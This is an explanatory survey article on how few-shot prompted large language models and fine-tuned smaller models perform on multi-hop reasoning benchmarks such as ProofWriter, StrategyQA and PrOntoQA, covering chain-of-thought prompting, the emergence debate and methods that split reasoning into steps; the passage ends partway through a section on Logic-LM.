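# Few-shot prompting of large language models versus fine-tuned smaller models on multi-hop inference

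## The two ways of getting a model to reason in several steps

Multi-hop inference means reaching a conclusion by applying two or more facts or rules in sequence. For example, if Ada lives in Lyon and Lyon is in France, then Ada lives in France, though neither fact is enough alone. Language models, which are programs that learn to predict words from large amounts of text, can make such inferences up to a point. Since 2020, researchers have compared two ways of getting them to do so. One is to show a large general-purpose model a few solved examples before asking the question. The other is to train a much smaller model on thousands of similar questions. The comparison matters in practice because the costs differ a lot. It also bears on whether multi-step reasoning in these models comes from their size, from training on the task, or from the chance to write out the steps.

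Either approach could plausibly do better, and published results point in both directions. A large model has processed far more text and may have picked up ways of drawing conclusions that carry over to new topics, but a small model's trainers can run it through the exact task a hundred thousand times. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used a model with no training on the task to beat the previous best score on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts each. In *Transformer-based Language Models for Reasoning in the Description Logic ALCQ*, Poulis, Tsalapati and Koubarakis (2024) found that a small trained model did much better than GPT-4 on logic problems. The two studies used different questions, different models and different rules for what a model could write before answering, so their results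 may not conflict.

### A three-hop problem worked by hand

For *ProofWriter*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) generated hundreds of thousands of questions, each with its own small set of facts and rules. Here is a problem in that style.

> Facts: Nora is blue. Nora is big. Omar is young. Dana is white.
>
> Rule A: Blue people are kind.
>
> Rule B: Anyone kind is young.
>
> Rule C: Anyone both big and young is quiet.
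>
> Rule D: Anyone young but not kind is big.
>
> Statement to judge: Nora is quiet.

Nora is blue, so by Rule A she is kind. Because she is kind, she is young by Rule B. She is also big, which is one of the given facts, so by Rule C she is quiet. The statement that she is quiet is therefore true, and deriving it took three rule applications, or hops, each of which after the first needed the result of the one before. The reasoning depth of a question is the number of steps in the shortest derivation of its answer, which here is three. If the facts also included that Nora is young, the depth would be one. A statement that is already among the facts has depth zero. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020), whose format ProofWriter adopted, also measured depth by the shallowest proof.

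Some papers count differently. Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Models Still Face Challenges in Multi-Hop Reasoning with External Knowledge*, points out that "hop" has no clear definition and counts the pieces of text that a question requires. Nora's question requires five sentences (two facts and three rules), so it has five hops by that count. Poulis and colleagues define depth as the smallest number of facts and rules that suffice, which, read literally, also gives five. A "depth 5" result in one paper may therefore be no harder than a "depth 3" result in another.

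Omar, Dana and Rule D play no part in Nora's proof. Researchers add such material, called distractors, because without it a model could score well by using every sentence in the input. Rule D is fairly misleading because it ends in "big", which Rule C needs, so a solver that matches words might follow it. Distractors lower accuracy. In Zhang's tests GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of 2022, answered 83 of 100 two-hop questions correctly when the input held only the passages it needed, and 73 when those passages made up a fifth of the input.

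Now take the statement "Omar is quiet", given only the fact that Omar is young. The closed-world assumption treats anything without a proof as false. Nothing proves that Omar is kind, so he counts as not kind. Rule D then makes him big and Rule C makes him quiet, so the statement is true. The open-world assumption treats a statement with no proof either way as unknown. Omar may or may not be kind, so Rule D can't be applied, and the right answer is "unknown". "Dana is quiet" is false under the closed-world assumption and unknown under the open-world one. Because the same text can have different right answers, a model's score means little unless the model uses the right assumption. Tafjord and colleagues built a version of their data for each assumption.

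### Training a small model on the task

Both approaches start with pre-training, in which a model learns from ordinary text for no particular task. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, hid 15% of the word pieces in 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia and trained their model to predict them. This training adjusts the model's weights, also called parameters, which are the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output.

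Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on examples of one task. For problems like Nora's, Clark and colleagues gave a model called RoBERTa the facts, the rules and the statement as one input and had it return a single number, with anything above zero meaning "true". After each batch of questions, the training procedure compares the outputs with the right answers and adjusts all the weights slightly to make the right answers more likely. Nora's problem would be one of about 70,000 in training. At test time, the model gets a problem with new people and new rules, and again returns a number.

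Fine-tuning a smaller model takes little computing. Devlin and colleagues could fine-tune BERT for any of their tasks in an hour at most on one of Google's specialised chips. Collecting the data takes much more work, at least where people have to write it. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, say that fine-tuning usually needs thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task, and *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters* (2021) uses a rate of about 480 human-written questions in an eight-hour day. At that rate, one person would need about 146 working days to write 70,000 questions. Puzzles like Nora's avoid this work because a solver, a conventional program that derives conclusions from formal rules without error, can label as many as anyone wants. That is one reason so much of the evidence on fine-tuning comes from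 artificial puzzles.

Brown and colleagues also warn that a fine-tuned model may do badly on data unlike its training set and may exploit accidental patterns in that set. If most training statements containing "not" happened to be false, a model could learn that pattern and look as though it were reasoning.

The small models in these comparisons are mostly encoders of 0.1 to 0.4 billion parameters. An encoder takes in the whole input at once and returns a label, a score or a stretch of the input, rather than writing text. The original, BERT, has versions with 110 million and 340 million parameters. RoBERTa keeps BERT's design but was trained for longer on roughly ten times the data, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). The DeBERTa family also changes the design, and the version in *DeBERTaV3* (2021) is pre-trained to detect words that a second network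 has swapped in. These models are still in use, and *Seq vs Seq* (2025) reports that the smaller BERT was downloaded 90 million times in March 2025.

Google's T5 takes text as input and produces text as output, so it can write a proof as well as a verdict. Its sizes range from 77 million parameters to 11 billion, the largest in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). ProofWriter is the name of both a dataset and a system, and the system is a fine-tuned version of the 11-billion-parameter T5.

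### Showing a large model some examples

OpenAI's GPT models write text from left to right, one piece at a time. They grew from about 100 million parameters in 2018 to 175 billion in GPT-3, which Brown and colleagues used to argue for few-shot prompting. Few-shot prompting means putting a handful of solved examples in the model's input without changing its weights. Giving only an instruction, with no examples, is called zero-shot prompting. For Nora's problem, the input might open with an example in which Ivo is red, red people are cold, and the statement "Ivo is cold" has the answer "true". A few more examples would follow, then Nora's facts, rules and statement. The model would then continue the text, ideally with "true".

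A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. To get one, the prompter changes only the examples. The answer about Ivo now reads "Ivo is red, and red people are cold, so Ivo is cold. True." Given examples like that, a large enough model tends to answer in the same way: "Nora is blue, so she is kind. Kind people are young, so she is young. She is also big, so she is quiet. True." The model can use each written conclusion in the next step, and it gets more computation for a longer problem. Without written steps, the model has to combine the facts inside the network, which researchers call latent reasoning. More recent reasoning models don't need such examples, because their developers trained them to write long chains of thought before answering, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding good outcomes).

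Prompting is appealing because eight examples, the number Wei and colleagues wrote for most of their arithmetic tests, can be written in an afternoon. But running a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on every question is expensive, and small changes to the prompt can have a large effect on accuracy. Wei and colleagues cite a case where just reordering the examples moved GPT-3's accuracy at classifying sentiment as positive or negative from 54.3% to 93.4%. Their own arithmetic results varied much less.

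"Prompted" here means only that the model had no training on the task at hand. It says nothing about whether the model writes out steps, and neither does "fine-tuned". All four combinations exist:

| | Gives only an answer | Writes out steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned | RoBERTa in Clark and colleagues | T5 in Tafjord and colleagues |
| Prompted | GPT-4 in Poulis and colleagues | PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, in Wei and colleagues |

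When a study compares a fine-tuned model that doesn't write out reasoning steps with a larger, prompted model that does, its result cannot show whether the training method, the steps or the size mattered.

### How errors compound

Long chains are hard even for a model that is good at single steps. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*. At 0.95 per step, that is 0.77 over five steps and 0.36 over twenty. At 0.99 per step, it is 0.95 over five steps and 0.82 over twenty, and the probability doesn't fall below one half until step 69. So a four-point gap on one step, which a short test could easily miss, grows to 18 points over five steps.

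Treating the steps as independent is a simplification. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) gives the general form, which multiplies the chances of getting each step right given that all the earlier ones were right. Those chances can vary between steps. Errors do cluster somewhat. In the reasoning traces behind *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), models erred on 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and on 8.9% of steps that followed an error. By a simple estimate, this clustering makes little difference, raising the chance of a flawless run over twenty steps from about 51% to 53%.

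The formula is further off on other data. Tafjord and colleagues trained one version of ProofWriter to make single inferences and then ran it repeatedly. In the closed-world tests it got 95.4% of one-step proofs right, which predicts 79% at depth five, but it scored 87.8%. In the open-world tests it got 97.8% at depth one, which predicts 89%, but it scored 86.4%. The largest gap is in *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), which had 19 models carry out chains of up to 20 linked jobs on simulated web services. The models completed the 20-job chains 33 percentage points more often than the product of the single-job success rates predicts. Part of the explanation may be that only some of the jobs depended on one another, so a model could often finish without doing all twenty. The formula is a decent first estimate for chains like Nora's, where every step is necessary, but it probably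 underestimates success on looser ones.

### What a fair comparison has to state

A reader can't tell much from "the trained model scored 95 and the prompted one 80" without knowing at least the following.

- Whether the prompted model could write steps. Poulis and colleagues capped GPT-4's replies at three tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which leaves room for "true" and not for an argument. Their trained DeBERTa cannot write steps either, so the cap is even-handed if the aim is to compare what happens inside the two networks. It is a handicap if the aim is to find out which approach solves more problems.

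- Whether the test is in-distribution for the trained model, meaning that the same procedure generated the test and training questions, or out-of-distribution. This can swing the result completely. On depth-five questions, the RoBERTa that Clark and colleagues trained on depths up to three scored 97.6%, and the one they trained on depths up to two scored 37.2%. Prompted models have a related problem, since the test questions may have been in the web text they learned from. Brown and colleagues looked for such overlap with GPT-3's training data and found that it barely mattered for most tests but may have inflated a few.

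- How many test items there are. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 80%, chance alone moves the score by up to about eight points either way. Samples of 100 are common for prompted models, because each answer costs money. The trained models often face thousands: Clark and colleagues had 2,003 questions at depth five alone, which brings the same margin under two points.

- What chance scores. Guessing gets 50% on true-or-false questions and 33.3% once "unknown" is an equally common answer. Guessing also hides broken chains. A model that is right on 95% of steps, and guesses whenever its chain breaks, would score about 89% on true-or-false questions at depth five, although it completes only 77% of the chains. And a score can fall below chance. Clark and colleagues' model with only depth-zero training got 11.2% at depth five, presumably because it had learned to look statements up and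 so rejected every true conclusion that the text did not spell out. When Patel, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-LogiEval*, put yes-or-no logic questions to GPT-4 and five other models, average accuracy went from about 68% at depth one to 43% at depth five. They blame early mistakes that carry forward. Mistakes followed by guessing would level off near 50% on a balanced test, though, so either the answers were lopsided or something was steering the models towards the wrong one.

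## StrategyQA: the 2022 case for prompting with worked steps

Unlike Nora's puzzle, which gives the model every fact and rule, a StrategyQA question requires the model to come up with both the facts and the reasoning steps. One example is "Can sunlight travel to the deepest part of the Black Sea?" The answer is no, because the sea is 2,212 metres deep and sunlight doesn't reach below 1,000 metres, but the question mentions neither number. The Allen Institute for AI, which hosts the dataset, lists three steps for answering it: find the depth of the sea, find how far light travels in seawater, and compare the two.

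Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, collected 2,780 of these yes-or-no questions from crowd workers. The average question takes 2.9 steps. Always answering "no" gets 53.9% on the test set. The researchers tried 100 questions themselves using Wikipedia and got 87% right. Most of their failures came from not finding the evidence.

The fine-tuned models did much worse. The main one, a RoBERTa that Geva and colleagues fine-tuned on three other question sets and then on StrategyQA, scored 63.6%. Giving it the top ten search results from Wikipedia didn't change its score, probably because the search found only about 17% of the relevant paragraphs. By May 2022 the best single model on the public leaderboard had reached 69.4%.

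### Steps in the prompt

For their StrategyQA prompts, Wei and colleagues picked training questions at random and wrote out the reasoning for each by hand. One question was whether a pear would sink in water. Before giving the answer, they wrote that a pear's density is about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, less than water's, so the pear would float.

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" tested prompts with and without worked steps on five families of models. The table gives StrategyQA accuracy for most of these families. LaMDA is an earlier Google model, and Codex is OpenAI's model for writing code.

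| Model | Parameters | Answer only (%) | With steps (%) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LaMDA | 0.4 billion | 46.4 | 24.9 | −21.5 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 54.1 | 46.8 | −7.3 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 59.6 | 62.2 | +2.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 62.4 | 65.4 | +3.0 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 53.6 | 50.0 | −3.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 65.9 | 65.4 | −0.5 |
| Codex | not public | 67.1 | 73.2 | +6.1 |
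| PaLM | 8 billion | 55.6 | 53.5 | −2.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 58.4 | 63.4 | +5.0 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 68.6 | 77.8 | +9.2 |

Without worked steps, the largest PaLM scored 68.6%, so size and general training had brought it about level with the best earlier system, which scored 69.4% on the leaderboard. With steps, it scored 75.6% according to the paper's main text and 77.8% according to its appendix.

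Worked steps helped more on mathematical word problems, raising PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, from 17.9% to 56.9%. A GPT-3 model that OpenAI researchers had fine-tuned and paired with a second model to check solutions scored 55%. PaLM with steps set new records on three of five such datasets and fell about two points short on the other two.

Below roughly 10 billion parameters, prompting with worked steps usually lowered accuracy. Wei and colleagues describe the small models' chains as fluent but illogical. Illogical reasoning alone doesn't explain why the smallest GPT-3 scored 0.9% with steps, since such reasoning should still get about half of yes-or-no questions right. The likely reason is that small models often repeated themselves or never reached an answer the researchers could score. The 8-billion-parameter models were also close to the score for always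 answering "no" even without steps, so they had little ability to lose.

### Longer problems than the examples

Two artificial tasks tested whether the steps would carry over to longer problems. In one, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so "Amy Brown" gives "yn". In the other, it tracks whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it and others don't. The names in the prompt all had two words. With steps, PaLM 540B got nearly all two-word names right, 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names. Without steps, it got 7.6% of two-word names right and failed on longer ones.

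The written procedure worked on longer inputs than the examples showed, but not much longer ones. Compounding errors can't explain the drop at four words, because if errors were independent across words, 94.8% accuracy on three words would imply about 93% on four. The extra length itself seems to have lowered accuracy, much as Clark and colleagues' RoBERTa did worse on proofs deeper than those in its training set. The wording of the examples also mattered. On the coin task, the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA scored 99.6% with one co-author's worked examples and 71.4% with another's.

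### Whether the steps do the work

Wei and colleagues tested two reasons, other than reasoning itself, why writing more text might help. In one control, the model wrote a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra computation with no content. In the other, it answered first and explained afterwards, so the answer couldn't depend on the explanation. On a test of judging whether sentences about sport are plausible, LaMDA 137B scored 59.5% with plain answers, 61.6% with dots, 63.0% with the explanation last and 85.8% with the reasoning first. This is good evidence that the content of the steps matters and that they have to come before the answer. They reported no such controls for StrategyQA, where steps raised LaMDA's score by only three points.

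A right answer also doesn't guarantee right steps. When Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's correct solutions to maths problems, the reasoning was sound in all but one or two. They expected wrong reasoning to reach the right answer much more often on yes-or-no questions, so PaLM's 77.8% probably overstates how often it reasoned correctly. In later tests on logic puzzles, many failures came from planning, or choosing which step to take next.

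### What the comparison held fixed

The 9.2-point difference at 540 billion parameters measures the effect of the worked steps, because the model's weights and the test questions stay the same. Comparing PaLM with the fine-tuned systems is much harder to interpret, because model size and the use of written steps change together. PaLM has more than a thousand times as many parameters as RoBERTa.

Knowledge is probably as important. When Geva and colleagues gave RoBERTa the relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, its score rose from 63.6% to 70.7%, which closed half of the 14-point gap to PaLM with steps without changing RoBERTa's size. Adding answers to the intermediate questions raised the score only to 72.0%, so missing facts weren't the whole problem. Zhang found the same dependence in a prompted model. GPT-3.5 answered 83 of 100 two-hop questions correctly with the relevant passages in its input,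 but only 40 without them. A test that supplies no facts favours models that learned more of them in training, and some of PaLM's lead over RoBERTa must come from that.

The way Geva and colleagues built the dataset also counted against RoBERTa. As crowd workers wrote questions, the team rejected any that were answered correctly by at least four of five fixed RoBERTa models, or by all three RoBERTa models that they kept retraining on the growing dataset. More than half of the submitted questions failed this filter. It is a reasonable way to remove questions with giveaway wording, but it also fills the test with questions that are hard for RoBERTa in particular, and there was no similar filter using PaLM.

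The test set has only 490 questions, so chance alone can move a score near 70% by about four points either way. PaLM's lead of six to eight points over the previous best is probably real but not huge.

Wei and colleagues did not run the experiment that would separate these factors. They did not fine-tune any models, so the 2022 paper has no results for PaLM trained on StrategyQA or for a small model trained to write out its steps. They thought that writing the reasoning for a whole training set by hand might cost too much, but they suggested generating it artificially. Other researchers soon did so and trained small models on steps written by a large model.

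### Emergence and the scoring objection

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) treat the size effect as one case of a general pattern. They call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, so that extrapolating the small models' scores would not have predicted it. Accuracy stays near chance over a range of sizes and then climbs. They also call a prompting technique emergent if it doesn't help until models reach some size, and they put the threshold for chain of thought on StrategyQA at the 62-billion-parameter PaLM.

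If multi-step reasoning is emergent in this sense, scale probably matters a lot, though Wei, Tay and colleagues didn't think it was the only factor. PaLM 62B beat chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA 137B and GPT-3 175B were still near guessing, and they suggested better training data and design differences as possible reasons. They also expected abilities to emerge in smaller models over time. One team had found that training a model to follow instructions worked only from 68 billion parameters up, but another soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion.

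The best-known objection, made by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, is that a sudden jump can come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer is five tokens long and earns credit only if all five are right, and that four models of increasing size get a single token right with probability 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

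| Model | One token right | All five right | Average number of wrong tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest | 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 3.1% | 2.5 |
| Third | 0.7 | 16.8% | 1.5 |
| Largest | 0.9 | 59.0% | 0.5 |

Measured per token, the models improve at a constant rate, but on the all-or-nothing score the first two look incapable and the last looks as if it has acquired a new skill. A short test makes this worse, because with only 100 questions the smallest model would score exactly zero about 78% of the time, even though its true accuracy is above zero.

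Multiple-choice scoring can have a similar effect. If successive models give the right option a probability of 0.40, 0.45, 0.49 and 0.51 on a two-option question, the score for that question is 0, 0, 0 and then 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues then checked this on real models. Small GPT-3 models seemed unable to do four-digit addition when the whole answer had to match. Performance improved smoothly with model size when the researchers instead counted how many tokens were wrong, and also when they kept the strict score but generated many more test questions. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the abilities that earlier work had labelled emergent showed up under just two scores, one for an exact match and one for picking the right option.

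The jump on StrategyQA was never very sharp. PaLM with worked steps scored 53.5%, 63.4% and 77.8% at three sizes, each about eight times the one before, and its answer-only scores also rose at each size. The gain from worked steps went from −2.1 to +5.0 points. Two smooth curves can cross, and the crossing point will look like a threshold if only the gain is plotted. Three sizes are too few to say more than that.

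Wei, Tay and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They had found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the probability of the right answer was already improving in models whose accuracy was still flat. But they pointed out that strict scoring of final answers doesn't explain why the intermediate steps become better than random. Users also often want strict scoring, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves say that their results don't show that emergent abilities are impossible.

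Researchers have not settled the question since. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought Schaeffer and colleagues' work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, rejects the claim that the abilities "evaporate" under other scores, and notes that part of Schaeffer and colleagues' case used a very strict cut-off for what counts as emergent. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes even with the kind of continuous measurements they recommend. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

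The dispute matters less for multi-hop inference than it may seem. Both sides agree that larger models did better in 2022, but they disagree about whether anyone could have predicted this. Neither position rules out that a smaller model could gain the same ability through different training.

### StrategyQA after 2022

The 2022 record didn't last long. OpenCodePapers' *Question Answering on StrategyQA*, an archived leaderboard, lists the best results of late 2022 at between 76% and 78%. In May 2023 Google's PaLM 2 reached 90.4%, above the 87% that Geva and colleagues had scored themselves when they could consult Wikipedia. PaLM 2 was still prompted with a few worked examples, but it also used self-consistency, in which the model writes several chains of reasoning and the most common answer is chosen. Future AGI's *What Is the StrategyQA Reasoning Benchmark?*, a software vendor's glossary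 entry, puts the leading models above 90% as of May 2026.

Scores this high are weak evidence of which current model reasons better. In a check of 100 questions, Geva and colleagues found 2% of the answers in dispute and another 4% ambiguous or impossible to confirm, so scores have little room to rise. The 2,290 training questions have also been public since 2021 with their answers, steps and evidence, so newer models may have been trained on some of them.

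Harder multi-hop tests left models more room to improve, at least in 2024. In *MoreHopQA*, Schnitzler, Ho and colleagues (2024) added a further operation to existing two-hop questions. For example, "What is the date of birth of the father of Louis XIV?" became a question about the date three weeks after that birth, which no passage states. People averaged 84.3% on a sample of the new questions. The five models tested, ranging from 7-billion-parameter models to GPT-4, handled the original questions well but struggled with the extended ones. Schnitzler and colleagues also asked each intermediate question separately. GPT-4 got the final answer and every intermediate question right in 38.7% of cases, compared with 33.4% for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Models released since then would probably do better.

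## ProofWriter and PrOntoQA: a model trained on a solver's steps against GPT-4

A model can get a StrategyQA question wrong because it lacks a fact, but puzzles like Nora's test only whether it can combine the facts it is given. Fine-tuned models have done very well on these puzzles, and in 2023 researchers compared one such model with GPT-4 on the same questions.

### Puzzles from a generator

Clark and colleagues called their models RuleTakers, and later papers use the name for the dataset too. A program generates each puzzle in formal logic by drawing up to 16 facts and up to nine rules at random. It applies the rules until nothing new follows and records the depth of each conclusion's proof. It then asks about some statements that follow, the negations of some that follow, and some that nothing in the text proves. Finally, templates turn the logic into English sentences such as "Big people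 are rough". The dataset has five sets of about 100,000 questions, each with a different maximum depth, and no collection of facts and rules appears in both training and test.

RoBERTa scored at least 99.2% in every version on new questions no deeper than those in its training set. It did much worse on deeper questions unless its training questions were deep enough. A model trained on depths up to two scored 71.1% at depth three and 43.4% at depth four, while one trained on depths up to three scored 98.8% at depth four. It isn't clear why training up to depth three was enough when training up to depth two was not.

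Clark and colleagues also checked whether RoBERTa's answers depended on the proofs. For statements that follow from the text, they deleted one sentence of the text at a time and asked again. Deleting an irrelevant sentence changed the answer less than 1% of the time. Deleting a sentence that the proof needs should always turn "true" into "false", but RoBERTa changed its answer only 81% of the time. In the other cases, it was probably relying partly on something other than the proof.

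Scores also fell when crowd workers rewrote the facts and rules in their own words. The best model trained only on template English scored 66.6% overall and 25.4% at depth four on these puzzles. Adding rewritten puzzles to the training data raised the overall score to 98.8%, even though the test used different rewrites. The near-perfect scores therefore hold for material like that in the training set.

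### Proofs in one go or one step at a time

Tafjord and colleagues trained T5 to produce proofs as well as answers, in two ways. One version writes the verdict and then the whole proof in a single output. The other makes one inference at a time, adding each conclusion to the text and running again until it finds nothing new. The researchers then look for the statement being tested among the conclusions. If neither the statement nor its negation is there, the answer under the open-world assumption is "unknown".

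Both versions answered at least 99.6% of the depth-five test set correctly when the single-output version was also trained to depth five. They differed when training stopped at depth three. The table gives the results on questions of depth five.

| Version, trained to depth three | Answers, open-world (%) | Proofs, open-world (%) | Answers, closed-world (%) | Proofs, closed-world (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
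| Whole proof at once | 93.7 | 35.1 | 72.9 | 27.4 |
| One step at a time | 98.8 | 86.4 | 98.9 | 87.8 |

A proof counts as correct only if it exactly matches a valid one. Even with such strict scoring, a model that gets 93.7% of the answers right and 35.1% of the proofs right can't be getting its answers from its proofs. It writes the answer first, so the proof can't help it reach that answer, as in Wei and colleagues' test with the explanation after the answer.

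Extra depth barely affects the step-by-step version because each run makes only one inference. It also did better on hand-written puzzles about electrical circuits, which neither version had trained on. On the largest set, it scored 97.1%, against 83.3% for the version that writes everything at once. It is inefficient, however, because it derives every possible conclusion before looking for the one it needs. On a long problem, the growing text can also exceed T5's default input limit of 512 tokens.

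### Valid steps in the wrong direction

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, judged prompted models on their steps as well as their answers. Their dataset, PrOntoQA, contains questions about chains of categories, mostly with invented names so that general knowledge can't help. A puzzle in this style might state that every dax is a blick, every blick is loud, every blick is a wug, and Rex is a dax, and then ask whether Rex is loud. The proof goes from dax to blick to loud. A model that writes "Rex is a wug" after "Rex is a blick" has made a valid inference that doesn't help answer the question.

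PrOntoQA's sentences are so regular that a program can turn a model's chain of thought back into logic. Saparov and He used this to classify each step by whether it followed from earlier ones, whether it skipped an intermediate step, and whether it belonged to the proof. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 models, including versions trained to follow instructions, eight solved examples followed by a question that needed one, three or five hops.

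Only the largest and newest model, text-davinci-002, did better than chance. On five-hop questions with invented names, 93.2% of its steps were strictly valid and 5.9% were invalid. If errors were independent, about 70% of five-step chains would contain only strictly valid steps. But accuracy on five-hop questions fell to chance when the puzzle listed its sentences in the reverse order of the proof. The 93.2% covers both orders, so this comparison is rough, but invalid steps alone don't seem to explain the failures.

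The main cause of failure was poor planning. In most of the failed chains, the first departure from the proof was a valid step that did not lead toward the conclusion. The model sometimes returned to the proof, but this became less likely the longer it had strayed. Taking the most common answer from several chains didn't remove the problem, and neither did examples that showed a search backing out of dead ends. When the categories were real and the statements true, accuracy did not drop between three and five hops, presumably because the model could skip steps it already knew.

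### Whether a transformer can learn to search

A prompted model may plan poorly because nothing in its training taught it to plan, or because transformers, the type of neural network behind all of these models, have trouble learning to search at all. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, tested the second explanation by training small transformers from scratch on a bare version of the problem. The input is a set of points joined by arrows, and the model has to name the next point on a path from a given start to a given goal. If each point is a statement and each arrow a rule, this is the same as choosing the next step of a proof whose rules have one condition each.

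Randomly drawn graphs rarely require a model to look more than one or two steps ahead, and a model trained on them did badly when it had to look five steps ahead. Saparov and colleagues then generated graphs that required every amount of lookahead equally often and gave no advantage to shortcuts. A six-layer model trained on 883 million of these, with up to 41 points each, was almost always right.

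They also found that, for each point, the model keeps a set of other points that can be reached from it, and each layer merges sets that connect. If point 1 leads to point 3 and point 3 leads to point 5, the next layer can store that 1 leads to 5. Since the sets can double in size at each layer, six layers could in principle cover paths of 64 steps. The trained models merged less efficiently, because nothing in training required that efficiency. A model trained on up to 12 steps of lookahead managed 13 and 14 but no more. Clark and colleagues' RoBERTa, trained to depth two, had a similar limit.

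With the model size fixed, the share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero as the graphs grew, and making the models bigger did not consistently help. Saparov and colleagues also let the models write out their search one step at a time, which needed fewer layers, but the models still struggled with larger graphs. They conclude that transformers will not solve the search task with standard training, though they allow that much larger models might acquire the ability. This is a big extrapolation, because their networks are tiny next to any language model. The results do show that a trained model can learn a real search procedure, and that it may learn one that reaches only slightly beyond its training data.

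### Splitting the work between prompts

A prompted model's weak planning can also be treated as a fault in how the model is used. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) splits each step into two calls to the model. For Nora's puzzle, the selection call would pick out "Nora is blue" and Rule A. The inference call would see only those two sentences, without the question, and write "Nora is kind". The program then adds this sentence to the text and repeats both calls. During selection the model only scores sentences already in the text, so it can't make up a fact.

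The tests covered ten sets of reasoning problems, five of them from ProofWriter, and used two models from DeepMind's Gopher family with five solved examples per prompt.

| Model and method | Average accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| 7 billion parameters, answer only | 2.94 |
| 7 billion, chain of thought | 41.32 |
| 7 billion, Selection-Inference | 58.75 |
| 280 billion, answer only | 31.19 |
| 280 billion, chain of thought | 44.03 |

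When the work was split up, the small model beat one 40 times its size. The 2.94% is misleading, though, because these scores required the model to write the answer in exactly the right form. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.31% without any steps when it only had to choose between listed answers. The fairer comparison is with chain of thought under the same scoring, where splitting the work raised the score by 17 points.

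Creswell and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model for selection and inference, which raised its ProofWriter score from 57.93% to 78.95%. Inference passed 99% accuracy after 300 training updates. Selection was trained for 40,000 updates and was less accurate on problems that needed more steps. This fits what Saparov and He found in GPT-3, that drawing a conclusion from the right two sentences is easier than finding them.

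Selection-Inference works forwards from the facts, as ProofWriter does. *LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) has PaLM work backwards from the statement instead. To show that Nora is quiet, the procedure looks for a rule that ends in "quiet" and finds Rule C, which requires her to be big and young. She is given as big. She is young by Rule B if she is kind, and kind by Rule A if she is blue, which is also given. The procedure never tries Rule D. If it runs out of rules to try, or reaches a set depth, it returns "unknown".

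This procedure uses a separate few-shot prompt for each of its four jobs: checking facts, finding rules, breaking a goal into parts and handling negation. On the ProofWriter questions that included "unknown" answers, LAMBADA's accuracy at depth five was 44% higher in relative terms than chain of thought's with the same model, and 56% higher than Selection-Inference's. On five-hop PrOntoQA it was 37% and 113% higher, respectively. LAMBADA also made far fewer calls to the model than Selection-Inference (nearly 12 times fewer at depth five), though still many more than chain of thought.

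Kazemi and colleagues' most useful finding may be that PaLM's chain of thought often reached the right answer through an incorrect proof. They read its reasoning on 50 depth-five ProofWriter questions that it had answered correctly, all with true or false answers. Only 28% of the chains were correct proofs. In 48% of the cases, the model had made up a fact or a rule, usually one that provided a shortcut to the right answer. In Saparov and He's PrOntoQA experiments, by contrast, accuracy on answers tracked accuracy on proofs fairly closely, so how well a right answer indicates a correct proof seems to depend on the dataset.

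Model size still mattered when LAMBADA split the work into parts. With the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, the parts that pick one fact or rule out of many performed much worse, and with the 8-billion-parameter version some parts performed close to chance.

### Giving the reasoning to a solver

A language model that is good at reading but bad at planning could do only the reading. In *Logic-LM*, Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-4 and two older OpenAI models to translate each puzzle into formal facts and rules, from which a solver derived the answer. For ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, the solver was Pyke, a program that applies rules to known facts until it has proved or disproved the statement. When a syntax error kept a translation from running, the system fell back on the model's chain of thought.

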